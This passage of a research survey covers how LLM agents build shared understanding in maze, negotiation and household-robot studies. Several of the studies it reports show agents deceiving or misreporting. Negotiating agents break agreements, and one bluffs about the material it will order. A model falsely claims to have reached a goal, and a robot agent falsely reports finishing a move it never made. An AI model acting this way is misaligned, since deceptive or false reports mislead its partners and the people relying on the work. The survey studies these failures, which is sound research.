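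They also want agents to keep a shared record of accepted commitments, separate from each agent's private memory. If the second agent guesses that the meeting is on New York time, that guess stays in its private memory. The agent then proposes "2 PM in New York", and the time goes into the shared record only when the first agent accepts. A plain transcript can't replace this record because it also contains suggestions that the partner ignored or rejected, and a model has to work out afterwards which ones still count.

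A2A's task history is not such a record either. The serving agent decides which messages to keep, and according to the specification, clients should not rely on messages to deliver critical information.

When an agent books the wrong flight, evaluators ordinarily check whether it used its tools correctly. İnan and colleagues would also ask whether it checked its interpretation before acting. They would audit the history of how the parties reached an understanding as well as the logs of actions.

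*Dialogue is the Plan* is a position paper with no experiments or working system, so it does not measure how much these changes would help. Some of the evidence it cites is also old, such as a 2023 finding that GPT-4 was far worse than people at working out the possible meanings of ambiguous sentences.

The proposal that agents ask for clarification above an uncertainty threshold helps only if the agent is uncertain, and neither agent in the 2 PM example doubted the time zone. A separate model that predicts trouble, like the one Shaikh and colleagues used to prompt clarifying questions, might help. Theirs worked on opening requests from people, though, and might not detect trouble between agents.

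The record of commitments depends on what counts as acceptance. In the basket experiment, it would have marked a description as accepted even when the matcher repeated it and then chose the wrong basket. İnan and colleagues require evidence of understanding, but a developer would need a stricter test than repetition, such as having the partner work out a consequence of what was said. For the meeting, the second agent could state the time in each person's time zone.

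İnan and colleagues also assume that the parties cooperate in good faith, and leave competition and manipulation aside. Their proposals therefore address shared meanings and the false security of hearing "confirmed", but not conflicting goals or untruthful reports. For example, a hotel's agent could ask for the customer's maximum price, record the answer as accepted and charge exactly that amount. The exchange would be well grounded, but the customer would have been better off if their agent had refused to answer.

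### What fixed formats do well, and where they stop

A simple fix for the 2 PM example is to make the time zone a required field, so that an ordinary program can reject any request without one before either agent touches the calendar. Unlike a model's decision to ask a question, this check takes almost no computation, gives the same answer every time, does not depend on a model noticing that something is missing, can be tested in advance, and lets an auditor see afterwards whether it ran.

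A2A allows this kind of repair. Messages can carry structured data as well as text, and developers can define extensions, which add fields with agreed meanings. In one of the specification's examples, the client attaches a latitude and longitude to the request "Find restaurants near me", so the serving agent does not have to guess where "me" is. Both sides have to support the extension, but the serving agent can mark it as required in its card, and must then return an error to any client that has not declared support.

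Human organisations work in much the same way. Hospitals use prescription forms and warehouses use order codes, even though their staff can talk to each other. Much of what is on a form is there because leaving it out once caused a serious mistake. A good form also saves its users from renegotiating the same point each time.

İnan and colleagues object that rigid formats make the parties do all this work at the beginning, whether or not they need it. They may well be right about a single unusual task. But designing one form for a million bookings takes far less effort than holding a million separate conversations about time zones. For routine work with known risks, the fixed format looks like the better choice, and *Dialogue is the Plan* includes no comparison of effort that would show otherwise.

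Their objection is stronger when something happens that the designers did not foresee. Suppose a hotel booking form has fields for the date, time zone, room type, price and number of guests. The customer uses a wheelchair and has asked for an accessible room, which the form lists as a room type. The hotel has one free on the fourth floor, but engineers will be replacing the only lift that week. Both agents fill in every field correctly and the program finds nothing missing, but the customer cannot reach the room when they arrive.

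The designers would probably add a field for lift repairs after the first complaint, but İnan and colleagues argue that a form cannot contain every such field in advance, and that trying to include them all makes it more burdensome without making it complete. In a human organisation, the form is seldom the only safeguard. A receptionist who knows about the lift can see "accessible room" and telephone the customer. Two agents can exchange the same warning only in free text. The hotel's agent has to realise that the repairs matter to this guest, and the customer's agent has to understand the warning well enough to turn the room down.

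## Can two agents build a shared understanding through talk alone?

When no form covers a situation, agents have to use ordinary language, as the hotel's agent would if it wanted to warn a guest about the lift. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents do this in *The Collaboration Gap* by having 32 models solve mazes alone and in pairs. Nearly all did worse in pairs, even though each model's partner was a copy of itself.

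### A maze that neither agent can see in full

Each maze is a six-by-six grid. About 30% of the cells are walls, and the route from start to goal usually takes seven to nine steps. A program gives each agent a copy of the map with roughly half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents move one step at a time, and both must agree to each step. Stepping into a wall ends the game. They have at most 50 turns and can write whatever they like, except that they must use a fixed phrase to announce that they have reached the goal.

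The idea comes from maze games researchers had used with people, such as Garrod and Anderson's. Partners have to agree on how to describe the maze, but a program can easily check whether their route is correct.

Because models can be too agreeable towards users, the system prompt explained that the "user" was only relaying messages from another agent, and a prefix marked each of those messages.

Every model played under three conditions, 100 times each. In the full-map condition, a single agent saw the whole map and only had to find a route. In the split-map condition, a single agent received both half-maps and had to combine them. In the paired condition, two copies of the model received one half-map each and had to talk to each other.

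Without the split-map condition, a poor result in pairs would be hard to interpret. An agent that cannot combine two half-maps will fail with or without a partner, and about a third of the models did significantly worse with the split map than with the full one. Only the further drop, from the split map alone to the split map in pairs, comes from having to work with a partner. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap. It can reflect more than misunderstanding, because a pair has to agree on every step and keep track of where it is, while a lone agent writes out its whole route and gets one chance to check it.

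The score gives partial credit:

score = (a − b) / a

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. They score 0 if they never leave the start, and (8 − 10) / 8 = −0.25 if they finish ten steps from the goal.

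### When rows and columns get swapped

There is no set format, so the agents have to agree on what a label such as "(1,2)" means. Two copies of grok-3, a 2025 model from xAI, failed to do so and misunderstood each other about the two cells next to the start, which was in row 1, column 1.

| Cell | First agent's map | Second agent's map | First agent's label | Second agent's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
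| Right of the start (row 1, column 2) | Open | Hidden | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| Below the start (row 2, column 1) | Hidden | Wall | (2,1) | (1,2) |

The first agent wrote coordinates with the row first but didn't say so. It suggested moving right to (1,2), which was open on its map. The second agent wrote the column first, so it took (1,2) to be the cell below the start, where its own map showed a wall. It rejected the move and proposed going down to (2,1), which the first agent had mistakenly listed as clear even though its map did not show that cell. The first agent then apologised for its suggestion and agreed that going down was safe, although the cell below the start was the wall.

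Both agents had stated where the start and goal were, and their answers matched. But the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are written the same way whether the row or the column comes first. If the goal had been in row 5, column 3, one agent would have written (5,3) and the other (3,5), and they could have noticed the difference before moving.

Another clue was a contradiction between the maps. Both showed the same maze, so a cell could not be open on one and a wall on the other. The first agent noticed this, but decided that a cell marked as a wall on either map must be a wall. It did not treat the contradiction as a sign of a misunderstanding, as the man asking about property prices did with an odd answer.

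*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same error in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a seven-by-seven street map, one agent listed six walls with their row and column numbers swapped. Its partner corrected some coordinates in the next message but did not question the walls, so the swapped positions influenced the route the two agreed on. The start and goal were again symmetric, at (0,0) and (6,6).

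### Scores in pairs

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models with each other. The clearest comparison involves two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, which could both solve the mazes alone.

| Opens the conversation | Replies | Mean score | Mazes fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
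| gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

The partial credit makes the weakest pair, two copies of gpt-4.1-mini, look better than it was, because they often got some of the way but almost never reached the goal. In the mixed pairs, o3 could veto any bad move, but neither mixed pair did as well as two copies of o3. The same two models scored 0.15 higher when o3 spoke first.

Two copies of GPT-5, the best model of 2025, scored 0.99, and the few runs counted as failures were errors in the automatic scoring. So two agents can build a good enough shared map through talk alone. Two copies of GPT-5-nano, a small model distilled from a larger one (trained to reproduce its outputs), scored only 0.38. Size does not explain all of the differences, because two copies of grok-3-mini scored 0.90 and two copies of the larger grok-3 scored 0.41.

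Some models worked well only with certain partners. Gemini-2.5-pro tended to write short messages, which worked well enough with a copy of itself (0.84). When it opened a conversation with the much weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the pair scored 0.54. The mid-sized gemini-2.5-flash, which is less capable than gemini-2.5-pro but wrote more, scored 0.71 with the same partner. A partner that needs more explanation may benefit more from a model that writes more than from a more capable one.

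Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48, partly because they sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing the next one. Clark and Schaefer expected people to end such a chain of acceptances quickly, but these agents did not always do so.

### The opening message and imitation

The first messages from o3 and gpt-4.1-mini are very different. In one game, o3 began by saying that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner and that it would write the row first. It listed every cell on its map, asked about the two hidden cells it needed for a safe first move, and asked where its partner was. gpt-4.1-mini explained what some of the symbols meant, said it could move right or possibly down, and asked what its partner could see near the start, but it didn't propose a way to name cells.

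When gpt-4.1-mini opened a game with o3, it only suggested moving right. In reply, o3 agreed, introduced row and column numbers and suggested another step to the right, but did not set out its map as it did when it opened the game itself. Davidson and colleagues call this style imitation. gpt-4.1-mini also imitated o3, adopting its coordinates and listing cells in the same way. On average, models also brought the length of their messages closer to their partner's.

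Garrod and Anderson's players also copied each other, but here the stronger model can pick up a habit of leaving out most of what the pair needs to know. The evidence that this happens regularly is weaker than the evidence for the effect of speaking order, because it consists of a few transcripts and the figures on message length.

Agreeing on moves one at a time is a poor way to share a map, because two agents may agree on a move for different reasons. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove a version of this for idealised agents that reason perfectly about probabilities. Suppose the agents have to choose between actions 0 and 1. Three clues, *b₁*, *b₂* and *b₃*, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the probability that action 1 is right is:

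p = 0.5 + 0.20 *b₁* + 0.15 *b₁b₂* + 0.10 *b₁b₂b₃*

Alice knows *b₁* and *b₃*, and Bob knows *b₂*. Say *b₁* is +1. Alice cannot use *b₃* without knowing *b₂*, so her estimate is 0.70 and she proposes action 1. Bob infers *b₁* from her proposal. His estimate is then 0.85 if *b₂* is +1, or 0.55 if it is −1. Either way, he also proposes action 1, so Alice learns nothing about *b₂*.

If Bob sent his estimate of 0.55 instead, Alice could infer that *b₂* was −1. If *b₃* was +1, she could then work out that the true probability was 0.45 and switch to action 0. In this example, agents that exchange only their preferred actions make the worse choice a quarter of the time, however long they talk. In the maze, "Shall we move right?" followed by "Agreed" has the same weakness, because the agents share only which move they prefer.

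### Does better grounding lead to better results?

Davidson and colleagues looked for a general link by having two models annotate 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. The annotators noted whether each agent established the start and goal with its partner, shared its map, and tried to merge the two maps. Each agent earns one point for each of these, so a pair can earn six. The pair gets two more points for merging the maps at the beginning, or one for merging them gradually. Dividing the total by eight gives a grounding score between 0 and 1. For example, if both agents establish the start and goal and share their maps, but only one tries to merge them and does so gradually, the pair scores (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 0.75.

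Across the pairings, the grounding score correlated with the maze score at 0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75 in the maze, compared with 0.47 for pairs that planned only the next few steps. But planning ahead seems to help only after grounding. In an analysis that controlled for model strength and several other factors, planning made no significant difference for pairs with a grounding score of 0, but added about 0.24 to the maze score for pairs with a grounding score of 1. An agent that plans a whole route without its partner's map has to guess what is in half the cells.

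Stronger models ground more and are also better at mazes, so part of this correlation may be due to model strength rather than grounding. Davidson and colleagues try to correct for this, but they rely on strength categories they chose themselves. They also calculate that a single unmeasured factor of moderate influence could weaken the result.

The same annotations covered disagreements, which occurred in about half the conversations. The odds of a disagreement were 0.60 times as high between two copies of one model as between two different models. If different models disagreed in 50% of their games, copies would disagree in about 38%. When copies disagreed, they were about as likely as other pairs to be arguing over strategy or the meaning of a term.

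A low rate of disagreement can be a good or a bad sign. Among conversations with a dispute, the odds that it concerned facts, such as what a cell contained, were about 40% lower when either a strong or a weak model opened the conversation than when a medium one did. Davidson and colleagues suggest that strong models leave less room for confusion, while weak ones are less inclined to object.

Objections can help agents correct mistakes. In one game, grok-3-mini proposed a step that gemini-2.5-flash rejected, saying a wall was in the way. Grok-3-mini replied that the map its partner had shared earlier showed an open cell there. Gemini-2.5-flash then said it had misread its own map, and they continued.

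### Why early help works better than a late rescue

Davidson and colleagues found stronger evidence that the opening matters by changing who wrote it. In their method, called relay inference, one model starts a conversation and another takes over its side after two, four, six or eight turns. The replacement sees all the earlier messages.

In one version, o3 wrote the first message and then a copy of its weaker partner took over, so two weak models had to finish the maze. That single message raised the score substantially for both gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. It could set the coordinates and describe o3's half of the map, which made the weaker models' job easier, but it could not have given away the solution because o3 had only that half at that point.

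In the reverse version, two weak models began the conversation and o3 later replaced one of them. The longer the weak models had been talking, the less the replacement helped. Davidson and colleagues think this is probably because o3 imitated the earlier messages. By the time it took over, its context was full of vague, step-by-step messages, including some now attributed to it.

At least part of the decline may have a simpler explanation. The weak models may already have walked into a wall, which ends the game, and a model that arrives later has fewer turns to help. To separate these causes from the effect of the earlier messages, researchers could give o3 the current position and both agents' map information, but none of those messages. If o3 then did much better, the messages would be contributing to the decline.

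Either way, developers who can afford only a few messages from an expensive model should use them at the beginning. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a compatible result using games in which each agent has private information. They fixed the total amount of text the models could write and varied the number of turns it was divided over. The models often did no better in conversation than when one agent wrote a summary and the other acted on it immediately.

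Rough phrases save effort only if partners notice misunderstandings and correct them easily. For models that don't, it is safer to write out the coordinates and the whole map at the start, though this takes more words.

### How far the result can be trusted

The scores depend on gpt-4.1, a model that reads each transcript and extracts the agreed route. A program then tries many ways of reading the coordinates and uses the most favourable one. When Davidson and colleagues had o3 and gemini-2.5-flash also grade a sample of the paired games, the three graders agreed fairly well on which runs had succeeded (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). At least one grader dissented on 29% of successes, compared with 5% of failures.

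Some good runs therefore counted as failures. GPT-5 sometimes labelled cells "r1c2", which the program could not interpret. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally split up to explore, which the rules did not clearly forbid but the scoring could not handle. These errors make a few models look worse than they were. But the graders agreed closely about gpt-4.1-mini, so the errors can hardly explain why two copies of that model almost never reached the goal.

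Long conversations did not cause the failures either. Most games ended within 20 to 40 messages, usually of under 100 tokens (short pieces of text) each, and agents seldom failed because they ran out of turns.

A more serious concern is that the instructions told the agents the game was timed and that they should hurry up. A lone agent got the same instruction, but it had no partner to agree coordinates with, so the pressure may have hurt pairs more. Davidson and colleagues varied the size of the mazes and the number of walls, but not this instruction. Some models also performed badly with the shared prompt. Cohere's command-a tended to report reaching the goal when it hadn't, and by the time the researchers noticed, the experiment was too large to change.

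Mazes are also unlike most work. Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in realistic tasks, where agents have more to agree on. That is a guess, and it could be wrong where both agents can inspect the same files or run the same tests, but early evidence from programming is consistent with it. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes more than 650 software tasks in which two agents could message each other while they worked, and the pairs did poorly once their code was combined. The mazes also give the agents no reason to mislead each other, unlike negotiations such as those in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026).

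### Newer models

The first version of *The Collaboration Gap* appeared in November 2025, so the results provide no direct evidence about models released since. Two later studies cover some of those models, but neither repeats all three conditions.

Sun and colleagues extended the test to 32 tasks and 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tasks included mazes and other spatial problems, questions about relations in a network, and constraint puzzles such as seating plans. Compared with working alone, pairs of every model did worst on the spatial tasks and best on the constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost about half of their solo performance when paired, and more capable models lost less. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than one copy working alone.

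However, Sun and colleagues always gave their lone agents the complete task rather than two halves to combine. Some of what they call the collaboration tax may therefore be the difficulty of combining the halves. The split-map condition in the original study separates out that difficulty.

Newer models could still fail very early. In a seven-by-seven maze, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro proposed moving right. The other copy repeated the move, the first agreed, and the second then declared the game finished after a single step, although they had never combined their two maps.

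The order effect did not clearly recur when Sun and colleagues paired the weak gpt-4.1-nano with stronger models. The average score barely changed with the order for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.73 either way) or DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.73 and 0.72). With GPT-5, the pair scored higher when the weak model opened (0.76) than when GPT-5 did (0.71). These averages cover all 32 tasks, so they could hide an effect in the mazes. Still, the evidence for letting the stronger model open comes mainly from the original mazes.

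Sun and colleagues improved results somewhat by telling agents to state only facts that one of them could see, to ask for missing facts, to combine both views before deciding, and to recompute the answer before accepting it. These instructions recovered about 38% of the loss overall and 27% on spatial tasks. Without the instruction to recompute, the recovery on spatial tasks fell to about 2%, although the margins of error are wide. Retracing the route is a stricter test of acceptance than saying "Agreed", and the instruction to recompute seems to have been the most useful of the four on these tasks.

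Shi and colleagues used the same kind of six-by-six maze with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. They tested free conversation with two of these models, and both pairs solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% alone with the full map, so a lack of maze-solving skill doesn't explain its failure. But the agents exchanged only a few messages before each move, and a maze counted as solved only if every move was right. The original study also found almost no complete solutions by pairs of GPT-4.1-mini, which agrees with part of this result.

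Agents did better when they shared a list of probabilities for the four possible moves instead of talking, but only after the probabilities were corrected. The models' own probabilities were unreliable, and for three of the four models they worked no better than naming a move. Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on past games to adjust each probability before the partner saw it, which at least doubled the number of mazes solved after four rounds.

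Part of the improvement had little to do with communication. Every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was right or down 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule that ignored any preference for up or left worked about as well as the trained program. For GPT-5, the program did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which suggests that the agents benefited somewhat from each other's probabilities. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-5 had already shown almost no gap on the original mazes.

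## Do agents repair misunderstandings and keep agreements?

Two agents in a maze both want to reach the goal, so once they agree on a step, neither has a reason to take a different one. Agents that act for different people often have to divide something up, and an agreement helps only if both stick to it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, by Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins at Stanford, tests whether agents keep such agreements. In its negotiation game, two agents discuss how to share a stock of materials, and then each places an order without seeing the other's.

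### A broken agreement

A game lasts four rounds, each starting with 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has $18 and may buy at most two kinds of material, at $1 for wood, $1.50 for stone and $3 for gold. It also has three private projects, which turn particular combinations of materials into points and can run more than once. Each agent can send up to five messages before ordering. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any material, both score zero. Afterwards, each agent sees the other's order but not the other's score.

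In one recorded round, the agents had these projects.

| Agent | Materials for one run | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 stone and 5 wood | 9 |
| Proposer | 6 stone | 3 |
| Proposer | 5 gold | 1 |
| Partner | 5 stone and 1 wood | 9 |
| Partner | 1 gold and 4 wood | 7 |
| Partner | 3 stone and 6 wood | 4 |

The proposer offered to take 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner. Each could then run its nine-point project once. The partner accepted and ordered its agreed share. But the proposer recalculated its own order from scratch in its private notes and found that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice.

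| | Proposer's order | Partner's order | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they agreed | 2 stone, 8 wood | 8 stone, 2 wood | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| What they ordered | 2 stone, 10 wood | 8 stone, 2 wood | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| One of the best joint plans | 7 stone, 5 wood | 1 gold, 4 wood | 12 + 7 = 19 |

They had ordered 12 wood between them, so neither scored. Even a selfish agent should have kept this agreement, because ordering 10 wood could help it only if the partner ordered none. Yao, Zou and Hawkins call the failure "proposer amnesia" and say that the notes contain no reference to the agreement. This slightly overstates the failure, because the agent assumed in its notes that the partner took "around 5-8 stone as discussed", so it remembered the stone but forgot the wood.

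In another game, Qwen 3.5 Flash offered to take 6 stone and some gold, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to take 4 stone and some wood. After Sonnet placed its order, Qwen calculated that 9 stone would earn it 27 points. Qwen then said it was taking all 10 stone and suggested that Sonnet use "the remaining stone", although there would be none. Both scored zero again.

### Talking helps, up to a point

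The main experiment consisted of 720 games, or 2,880 rounds, between Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing, including copies of the same model. Yao, Zou and Hawkins varied how far the agents' interests conflicted, using the ratio:

compatibility = *M* / (*V₁* + *V₂*)

Here *M* is the highest total the pair can earn together, and *V₁* and *V₂* are what each could earn if it had the whole stock to itself. In the round above, each agent could earn 18 alone, so the compatibility was 19 / (18 + 18) = 0.53. The games used compatibility values of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At 1, both agents can each earn as much as they could with the whole stock, if they choose plans that fit together.

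The researchers used only scenarios that every model had solved alone, on its first attempt, when shown both agents' projects. This was to rule out an inability to do the arithmetic, though a model may still calculate less well during a negotiation. To measure how much the conversation contributed, they ran a second baseline without it, using only pairs of copies of the same model.

| Compatibility | Share of best joint score, without talk | With talk | Rounds lost to over-ordering, without talk | With talk |
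|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 63% | 78% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 75% | 67% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 87% | 39% | 9% |

Talking helps even when the agents' interests are fully compatible. In 82% of the games with talk, the pair achieved the best joint result in at least one round.

Pairs of different models sometimes did better than two copies of the same model. When interests conflicted most, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the best joint score, compared with 64% for two copies of Sonnet and 68% for two of GPT-5 mini. The mixed pair over-ordered in 11% of rounds, against 23% for two copies of GPT-5 mini, but didn't find the best plan more often. In the basket experiment, by contrast, different models understood each other's descriptions badly. Yao, Zou and Hawkins suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict. Perhaps two copies are more likely to go after the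 same material, though the experiment doesn't test this.

### Four ways to fall short

Yao, Zou and Hawkins group the failures under four headings. The first is a lack of shared history. In half the games, they wiped one agent's context after every round, so it had no memory of its partner. This reduced the share of rounds with the best joint result by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. Sonnet did slightly better when the context was wiped, possibly because it tended to use all its messages instead of ordering early.

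A shared history can also make a pair do worse. When their interests were fully compatible, copies of Qwen reached the best result in 38% of rounds with a continuous history and 50% without one. Pairs with a history often settled on a mediocre split in an early round and kept repeating it.

This is part of the second failure, clinging to early proposals. After a round in which they had over-ordered, pairs repeated the same orders only 0.6% of the time, and they scored points in 83% of these next rounds. After any other round, they repeated their orders 55% of the time. Repair worked best when the failure was obvious, because agents can tell from a score of zero that something went wrong but cannot tell from a score of 18 that 19 was possible.

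Agents also accepted some proposals before they knew enough to judge them. Explicit offers such as "you take this much" usually came in the first message, and Sonnet accepted 44% of them, compared with 21% for GPT-5 mini. In games where the projects changed every round, this led to poor results more often than not. Yao, Zou and Hawkins make that claim about the games in general, but in the other games, pairs that followed an offer exactly reached the best result slightly more than half the time. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) describes an agent design with a separate step for deciding whether to accept a proposal, which might discourage hasty agreement.

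The third failure is splitting materials equally. Both agents ordered the same amount of a material in 12.5% of rounds, and just under half of these rounds fell short of the best joint result. In one game, an agent explained that it could earn 18 points with 6 stone, but then agreed that each agent would take 5 as a "middle ground". Pairs also very rarely took turns having the larger share, and they alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2% of the games with fixed projects.

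Some of these shortfalls may not be failures, because the instructions told each agent to maximise its own points, not the pair's. In the round with the wood, the best total of 19 could give the proposer 12 points and the partner 7, or the proposer 1 and the partner 18. An agent can understand the game and still prefer a certain 9 points to a possible 7.

The fourth failure is that agents lose track of what was promised or what a word referred to. Yao, Zou and Hawkins had a language model label every round, and it found a broken public commitment in 42% of the rounds with over-ordering and 7% of those with the best result. On a sample of 40 rounds, the model's labels agreed fairly well with a human's (kappa of 0.63).

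However, the definition of a commitment is broad enough that "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" can count. Some broken commitments also look deliberate. In one game, an agent complained in its private notes that its partner had lied about which material it would buy. It then told the partner that it was leaning towards fibre, but ordered mostly silicon. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample of private reasoning reads, "They might want gold. I should bluff." Yao, Zou and Hawkins acknowledge that they have not fully separated failures of grounding from deliberate defection.

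The set-up also made one misunderstanding more likely, because both agents' projects were named "project_a", "project_b" and "project_c" but had different requirements. In one game, an agent said that project_c required 2 stone, and its partner replied that project_c required 5 gold, not stone. Each was right about its own project, but both treated the other's statement as a mistake. They never resolved the misunderstanding, although their instructions said that the other party had different projects.

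Another pair did repair such a misunderstanding. One agent proposed a division based on wrong requirements for its partner's project. The partner corrected them and suggested new amounts. The first agent accepted, and both ordered what they had agreed.

### Robots that agree on something false

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, gave household tasks in a simulator to pairs of agents with no competing interests. One agent controls a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid, and only the humanoid can clean objects, fill them or switch them on. They start in different rooms. Each has a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen, and can learn about the rest only by exploring or from its partner's messages.

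Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compare the two agents' records using two measures. Observation overlap is the number of things both agents have seen, divided by the number at least one has seen. Belief overlap is the same ratio, calculated after adding to each agent's record whatever its partner has mentioned. Belief overlap minus observation overlap gives the contribution of dialogue.

As an invented example, suppose the robot has seen a table, a kettle and a cup, and the humanoid has seen the same table, a lamp and a chair. They have both seen one of the five objects, so the observation overlap is 1/5 = 0.20. If the robot mentions the kettle, the belief overlap rises to 2/5 = 0.40, an increase of 0.20 from dialogue. If the robot also mentions a vase that neither has seen, the vase enters only the humanoid's record, and the belief overlap falls to 2/6 = 0.33.

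The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version, an agent had to use a turn to send a message instead of acting. In another, it could attach a message to any action without using an extra turn.

| | No messages | A message takes a turn | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 71% | 53% | 41% |
| Average share of each task completed | 76% | 72% | 52% |
| Both agents choose the same action at once | 94% | 2% | 22% |
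| Observation overlap | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Belief overlap | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Agents that could talk completed fewer tasks, even though they looked much better coordinated because they rarely duplicated each other's work. When messages took up a turn, the success rate also fell by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large.

Duplicating work is wasteful, but it may protect a task from one agent's mistakes. If both agents look for the same kettle and one fails, the other may still bring it. In several episodes with messages, one agent reported that a stage was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with the work unfinished. In the same episodes without messages, they kept working and finished the remaining parts.

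A task with free messages shows how agents can come to accept such an error. The agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. The robot first reported, falsely, that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid correctly reported that it could not find the kettle, but in its next message it confirmed that the first stage was complete. Meanwhile, the robot had said that it did not know where the kettle was. The humanoid then told the robot that the kettle was already in the entryway, and the robot accepted this.

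The agents failed to find the lamp and agreed to skip it, then skipped the backpack too. Finally, the humanoid reported collecting the kettle from the entryway and placing it on the chair. The pair had completed none of the task, whereas silent agents completed 83% of it. The conversation contains a correction and an acceptance, as a successful repair would, but the correction replaced a true statement with a false one. Neither agent checked the entryway before accepting the correction.

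Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame such false content for the drop in belief overlap. About two-thirds of the things that agents mentioned by their simulator names were in neither agent's record. When the researchers excluded these, dialogue increased the overlap by 0.19 with costly messages and 0.06 with free ones. Agents also often mentioned things their partner already knew, especially when messages were free and agents kept sending nearly identical status reports.

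The measure has some weaknesses. It adds an invented object to the listener's record but not to the speaker's, so the overlap falls even if both agents later act as though the object exists. An object in neither record is also not always invented, because an agent may be talking about something that the task names but nobody has found yet. In one episode that ended in complete success, the robot accurately reported that it had placed a toy pineapple on a counter, but the report contained two names that the program classed as unknown to both agents.

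The effect on success is easier to interpret, though the sample is unclear. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report a comparison of 80 episodes, but the silent agents' success rate of 0.706 would mean 56.5 successes out of 80. All three models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether newer models make as many false reports.

### Training an agent to interrupt

If agents accept each other's claims too easily, a third agent could interrupt and make them think again. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025) calls this productive friction, which it defines as an intervention that prompts people or agents to reconsider a belief in light of evidence, without giving them the answer. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) later put agents trained to intervene in this way into simulated group discussions.

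In one task, a well-known logic puzzle, four cards show D, A, 4 and 7. The group must name the fewest cards it needs to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but nothing behind it could break the rule. A useful interruption might be to ask what the group would learn from turning over the 4.

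The group may not react as the interrupting agent intended. If the agent suggests turning over an odd number, the group might add the 7 but keep the 4, and the answer would still be wrong. Nath and colleagues argue that common training methods ignore this. One of these is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. The mathematical guarantee behind it assumes that the action a model selects is the action that takes place. In a group, the partners turn the suggestion into an action of their own:

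*P*(*a* | *s*) = Σ *π_I*(*a′* | *s*) × *π_C*(*a* | *s*, *a′*), summed over all suggestions *a′*

Here *s* is the conversation so far, *π_I* is the probability that the interrupting agent makes suggestion *a′*, and *π_C* is the probability that the group responds to it with action *a*. Standard training optimises *π_I* as though *a* always equalled *a′*.

As an invented example, suppose training gives a short suggestion, "What about the 7?", a value of 1.0, and a longer one, "Would the 7 tell you more than the 4?", a value of 0.9. Both values assume that the group then swaps the 4 for the 7. But suppose the group makes the swap half the time after the short suggestion and 90% of the time after the longer one, and scores nothing when it doesn't. The real values are then 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so standard training would favour the worse suggestion.

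Nath and colleagues extend a 2021 proof by Langlois and Everitt to DPO and related methods. The result means that models trained this way aren't guaranteed to choose well, though they won't always choose badly. The problem also depends on what the training rewards. If developers scored each suggestion by what the group ended up doing, the score would already include the effect of the partners' changes.

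GPT-4o played both the interrupting agent and the group, and rated several possible interruptions at each turn. Nath and colleagues used the best and worst of these to train versions of Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model. Their own method also gives the model a description of the current disagreement, and compares the two interruptions with and without that description. They tested each version in 50 discussions per task, with copies of GPT-4o-mini as the group. In a second test, they instructed the group to acknowledge each interruption but not act on it.

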